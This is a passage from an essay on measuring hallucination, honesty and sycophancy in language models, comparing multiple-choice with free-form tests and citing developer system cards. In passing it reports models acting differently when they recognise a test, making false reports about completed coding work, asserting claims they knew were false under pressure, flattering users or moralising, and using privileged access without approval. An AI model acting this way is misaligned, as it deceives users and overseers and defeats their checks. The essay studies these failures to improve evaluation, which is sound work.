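Multiple choice therefore probably makes small models more likely to classify a prompt as a test. Neither study tested frontier models or measured whether recognising a test made a model behave more safely. If recognition did have that effect, safety scores should be higher on multiple-choice tests than on written ones, but Wang and colleagues and Gringras both found them lower. Test recognition more plausibly explains flattering questionnaire answers than poor choices on safety questions.

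### What a mismatch tells an evaluator

When a model writes safe answers but picks the wrong options in forced-choice tests, the evaluator should first check whether it can handle the format, using ordinary knowledge questions scored by the same rule, with the options in every order. If the model passes those and still fails the safety items, it can't reliably tell a safe text from a harmful one. This matters most if someone plans to use it to filter other models' output or to choose between proposed actions. Its own replies may still be safe, but they need testing on unfamiliar kinds of request, because a model that has learned only the style of a safe reply is likely to fail on those.

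A model that chooses safe answers but writes unsafe ones puts users at greater risk than a model that does the reverse, because users receive the written replies. Its choices show that it can identify the approved answer, perhaps because the options or the wording reveal it. That ability may be useful for training, but it doesn't make the replies safer. Similarly, if a model describes itself as cautious but gives reckless advice, evaluators should judge it by the advice.

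## What a safety claim can rest on

Judging a model by its advice makes sense when the claim is about its advice. A developer might instead claim that the model can recognise bad advice, or that a change in training has made its advice safer for the people who use it, and these claims need different evidence.

### Three claims and their evidence

| Claim | What a discriminative score supports | What a generative score supports | What neither shows | Example |
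| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model can tell true from false | The claim itself, for the kinds of falsehood in the test, if answer bias and clues in the options don't explain the score | Part of it. A true reply suggests that the model has the knowledge, but a false one doesn't show that it lacks it | Whether the model would catch kinds of error that the test leaves out | LLaVA-1.5 described a clock that wasn't there, then correctly answered no when asked about it |
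| The model tends to write truthfully | Very little | The claim itself, for similar prompts, if the score also covers omissions and evasions | How the model writes in other situations, such as a long conversation | GPT-3 was truthful on 58% of TruthfulQA's questions, but both truthful and informative on only 21% |
| This intervention reduces the failure in use | A change in how the model picks between given answers | A reduction on the test prompts, if a sham control doesn't produce the same one | How often the failure happens with real users | Steering Llama 2 13B towards refusal changed its A/B answers a lot and its written refusals hardly at all |

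For some jobs, the yes/no test is the realistic one because the model's task is itself a yes/no decision. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how a second model in Codex, the company's coding tool, can review commands that would run outside a restricted environment and block the unsafe ones. Anyone relying on that reviewer needs to know how often it blocks safe commands and how often it lets unsafe ones through, much more than how well it writes about computer security.

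For an assistant that writes to users, the score on the free-form test matters most. A claim that an intervention improves behavior in actual use is the hardest to support, because it requires evidence both that the intervention caused the improvement and that the improvement holds outside the test.

### When two measures should agree

Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the property it is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where nobody can measure a trait such as extraversion with a ruler. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two of its classic conditions to language models:

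- Convergent validity: two measures of one property should move together.
- Discriminant validity: a measure shouldn't move just as closely with measures of other properties.

In the 2023 safety tests of 14 chat models, multiple-choice safety scores correlated much more strongly with multiple-choice science scores than with written safety scores, though the written scores had little room to vary.

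Free-form metrics can also disagree with each other. When Kulkarni and colleagues looked at whether larger models hallucinate less, their GPT-4 judge was the only metric that consistently showed an effect of size. Scores on a metric based on similarity in meaning sometimes got worse as the models grew.

*Quantifying construct validity* uses a latent factor model to express these conditions. In its simplest form, with one hidden ability, the model looks like this:

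score = weight × hidden ability + part specific to the test

Two tests of the same ability correlate because they share the first term. But an intervention can also change one test's score through the second term, and then the other test's score may not change.

### Why correlation across models doesn't show transfer

Ten imaginary vision-language models each have some skill at recognising objects. A model's score on the yes/no test is that skill minus the points it loses to answer bias, and its score on the free-form test is the same skill minus the points it loses while composing a description.

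| Model | Skill | Lost to answer bias | Closed score | Lost in writing | Written score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60 | 8 | 52 | 20 | 40 |
| B | 64 | 4 | 60 | 23 | 41 |
| C | 68 | 7 | 61 | 19 | 49 |
| D | 72 | 5 | 67 | 22 | 50 |
| E | 76 | 9 | 67 | 21 | 55 |
| F | 80 | 4 | 76 | 18 | 62 |
| G | 84 | 8 | 76 | 22 | 62 |
| H | 88 | 6 | 82 | 20 | 68 |
| I | 92 | 5 | 87 | 19 | 73 |
| J | 96 | 4 | 92 | 21 | 75 |

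The closed and written scores have a correlation of 0.98, which is very strong convergent validity. The developer of model E then removes its answer bias, and its closed score rises from 67 to 76. Models F and G also score 76 on closed questions, and both score 62 in writing, so the developer might expect E's written score to rise from 55 to about 62. It stays at 55 because answer bias never affected the written descriptions.

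Applying the same fix to all ten models would raise the average closed score from 72 to 78 and leave every written score unchanged. The correlation would rise to 0.99 because the fix removes a source of variation unrelated to writing. A developer who checked the correlation before and after would see it improve, even though the fix hadn't transferred to the written test at all.

The models' scores move together because the models differ in skill, which affects both scores. Similarly, children with bigger feet know more words because they are older. A change that raises one score without improving skill therefore need not raise the other.

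Even if scores on two tests correlate weakly across models, the same training can improve both. POPE, which asks yes/no questions, and THRONE, which scores free-form answers, ranked eleven models very differently, yet training LLaVA to write a list of objects first improved its scores on both.

To show that an improvement on one test transfers to the other, researchers have to apply an intervention to a model, keep everything else the same, and see whether both scores move. With many interventions, they can check whether the changes in the two scores are correlated. On TruthfulQA, changes in the ranking score and in judged truthfulness were closely correlated for edits to activations but not for decoding rules. Evidence of transfer for one family of interventions is therefore little help to the developer of another.

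### What benchmark designers check

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, with 29 experts reading the papers. Only 35.2% of the papers compared the new benchmark with others for similar phenomena, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. Of the benchmarks, 18.5% used only multiple choice and 17.8% used only free responses. 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

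These percentages are approximate. Two people reviewed a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also covers papers that introduce benchmarks, and the percentages may differ for papers that introduce interventions. But researchers test most interventions on someone else's benchmark, so if the benchmark's designers skipped a check, researchers who use the benchmark are likely to skip it too.

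Bean and colleagues recommend measuring how the answer format affects performance and separately testing any skill the format requires. They also recommend splitting a phenomenon into its parts. This matters for honesty and sycophancy, where two tests with the same name can measure quite different behaviour.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

A system card is the report that a developer publishes about the tests it ran on a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of September 1 covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra followed two days later. These are their main measures of hallucination, honesty and sycophancy:

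| Measure | What counts | Result for the new model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's audit, sycophancy | Unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition | Lower overall than in earlier models |
| Anthropic's audit, input hallucination | Misrepresenting files, tool results or the user's earlier messages | Significantly lower than in earlier models |
| Anthropic, AA-Omniscience | Correct answers minus incorrect ones, with abstentions counting as zero | 0.57, slightly below Mythos 5 but within the margin of error |
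| Anthropic, MASK | Replies that don't contradict the model's own stated belief under pressure | Less honest than other recent Claude models |
| OpenAI, conversations flagged by users | Any factual error, and any repeat of the error the user flagged | Substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| OpenAI, coding deception | False reports about completed work, checks or access to tools | About a quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's rate |
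| OpenAI, broken search tool | Final messages that don't admit that search was unavailable | About a tenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's rate |

All seven tests score what the model writes, so claims based on them rest only on the generative format. (AA-Omniscience is "closed-book" only in the sense that the model can't search for the answer.) Closed tests appear elsewhere, such as the BBQ test of social bias in Anthropic's card. But these two companies tend to rely on generative tests, unlike many academic papers on interventions, which rely on closed questions.

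Free-form tests are the better choice for claims about how a model writes, but it is hard to tell from their scores why a model fails. If Mythos 5.1 gives a wrong answer on AA-Omniscience, it may hold a false belief, or it may have guessed and would reject the answer if asked about it. Asking the model about its right and wrong answers in new conversations would help to tell the two apart.

MASK already establishes what a model believes, then checks whether the model contradicts that belief when a user or a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) pushes it to. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent models to write, for example, that the moon landing was faked. In its reasoning, the model recognised that the claim was false but judged the request to be low-harm. A score for the text alone couldn't have shown that the model knew the claim was false.

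The MASK result also seems to conflict with Anthropic's audit, which found the same model somewhat more honest than its predecessors. Both tests are free-form, so the format can't explain the conflict. The audit's user-deception measure counts deception that nobody asked for, while MASK pressures the model to say something false. A developer who reported only one of them as "honesty" could truthfully claim an improvement or a decline, depending on which one they reported.

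Abstentions can hide a similar change. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers, so its net score barely changed. Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and 25 incorrectly, and another answers 50 correctly and 5 incorrectly. Both have a net score of 45, but the first makes five times as many false statements. *Behold Mythos!* reports that an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience but 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it didn't know the right one.

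A sycophancy score also needs a second score alongside it, because a model can flatter less by discouraging everyone. Anthropic's audit includes a "wet blanket" score for replies that are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic than Mythos 5 but did worse on this score. Anthropic also listed the wet blanket score as an exception to the improvements in Claude Sonnet 5, which had become less sycophantic too.

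OpenAI's card gives a good example of correcting for length, though for health advice rather than hallucination. Longer answers can score higher on HealthBench, which checks written answers against lists of criteria, because they have more chances to meet a criterion. OpenAI therefore subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 with answers averaging 2,313 characters, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.6 with answers averaging 1,764. The correction reverses their ranking, putting GPT-5.6 Sol at 57.0 and GPT-5.5 at 56.5.

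### A minimum test for an intervention

A developer who wants to claim that an intervention reduces a failure in written text should do at least the following:

1. Choose the smallest improvement worth having, and fix the intervention's settings before looking at any test result.
2. Test both formats on the same items. For images, this means asking about a set of present and absent objects and, in a separate conversation, requesting a description of the same picture.
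3. Report the closed results as hit rates and false-alarm rates, or as d′ and a criterion, so that readers can separate sensitivity from answer bias. Vary the order and labels of any options.
4. Report the written failure rate together with length and with whatever the model could sacrifice to lower it: recall for descriptions, informativeness for factual answers, and useful encouragement for sycophancy.
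5. Compare the intervention with the unmodified model and with a sham control that copies its side effects.
6. Use enough prompts to detect the improvement chosen in step 1.

Fixing the settings matters because a developer who tunes an intervention separately for each format is testing two interventions. Gao and colleagues fixed the direction, layer and strength of their steering vectors before changing how the answers were labelled. For their largest set of label changes, they also required each model to pass a check, with an 80% pass mark, that it understood the new labels. Without this check, a model that misread the options could look as if it had resisted steering.

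The right sham depends on the side effect. For an edit that shortens descriptions, a developer can cut the original model's descriptions to the same lengths. If this lowers the rate of invented objects just as much, the edit is no better than a word limit at reducing them. For a steering vector, the sham can be a random vector of the same magnitude, applied to both the written prompts and the A/B questions.

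Pres and colleagues proposed that tests of steering should use open-ended text, take the model's probabilities into account, allow comparison across behaviours, and include a baseline. Their own metric focuses on the examples where the unmodified model's preference for the right behaviour is weakest. This is sensible for an intervention meant to fix failures, because a model that already behaves well on most prompts has little room to improve on them, so an average over all prompts can hide a real effect.

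For step 6, let p₁ be the failure rate before the intervention and p₂ the rate after it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each version of the model needs about this many prompts:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Failure rate before → after | Prompts needed for each version |
| --- | --- |
| 40% → 20% | 80 |
| 40% → 30% | 350 |
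| 40% → 35% | 1,470 |
| 2% → 1% | 2,320 |

These numbers are for separate samples, and giving both versions the same prompts usually reduces them. If the fall from 40% to 30% comes from 14% of prompts going from failure to success and 4% going the other way, about 140 prompts are enough. But the intervention will often differ less from a good sham than from the unmodified model, and detecting a smaller difference takes more prompts.

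If the free-form failure rate falls by more than it does with the sham intervention, and nothing important gets worse, the developer can claim a reduction on prompts like those in the test. That claim doesn't require a better yes/no score, and a flat or slightly lower one doesn't refute it. The yes/no score can help explain the result, and a flat or lower score is a reason for caution if someone also plans to use the model as a checker. If only the yes/no score improves, the developer may have a better checker but has no evidence that the model fails less often in its own writing.

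### The objection that this costs too much

With 500 prompts, both formats and three versions of the model (original, modified and sham), the test needs 3,000 replies, and a judge must score 1,500 of them. That is small by developers' standards. Anthropic's audit ran about 4,100 investigations for each model, most of which contained many conversations. In the comparison by Chandak and colleagues, written answers with a matching judge also cost no more than multiple choice.

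Human checking, which shows whether the judge makes more mistakes on one version than on another, takes the most time. One person who spends two minutes on each of 200 replies needs almost seven hours. A university group can do that for one final comparison, but not for every setting it tries before that.

Rejecting every intervention that fails an initial round of closed questions would save effort but discard some useful interventions. Training LLaVA-1.5 on object lists slightly lowered its direct yes/no score but made its descriptions far more accurate. For a claim about a model's writing, fifty written replies are a better first filter. They are too few to detect a small effect, but they will usually reveal a large one, as well as problems such as replies that never end.

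### The objection that laboratory prompts aren't real use either

A free-form prompt can be just as artificial as a yes/no question, which limits what a generative score can support. Few people ask a chatbot to describe a stock photograph in detail, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. But a free-form test is still closer to ordinary use, because it involves most of what causes errors in descriptions elsewhere. These causes include the choice of what to mention and the model's reliance on its own earlier words, both of which are absent from a yes/no question.

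Prompts from real users help, but the way they are selected can skew the results. OpenAI's hallucination test uses conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, and OpenAI warns that the error rates are therefore much higher than in ordinary use. The selection can also distort comparisons between models. If an old model and a new one each get 10% of topics wrong, but not the same topics, neither is better overall. Yet on conversations flagged for the old model's errors, the old model will fail almost every time and the new one about 10% of the time. OpenAI describes the source only as its "prior models", so it's hard to say how much of Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol comes from this selection. A random sample of conversations would avoid the problem.

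Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos 5.2's internals linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. The post criticises Anthropic for doing little to estimate how that awareness changed the model's behaviour.

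OpenAI's deployment simulation comes closer to real use. The company simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks and labelled the results for misaligned behaviour, such as using privileged access without clear approval. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for the more serious cases than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI treats this mainly as evidence about its own internal use, since outside customers have different tasks. The same approach could work for hallucination. The model would answer a random sample of conversations with and without the intervention, and a judge would assess the answers without knowing which were which.

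Even a good simulation can't show how users would have reacted to a different reply. The best evidence that an intervention reduces a failure in use would come from switching it on for a random share of real conversations and comparing their error rate with that of the rest. Random assignment would make the two groups of users and questions alike on average, so a difference in errors beyond chance would be due to the intervention. Without such a comparison, a developer can still claim a reduction on the prompts it tested, and should say what those prompts were.
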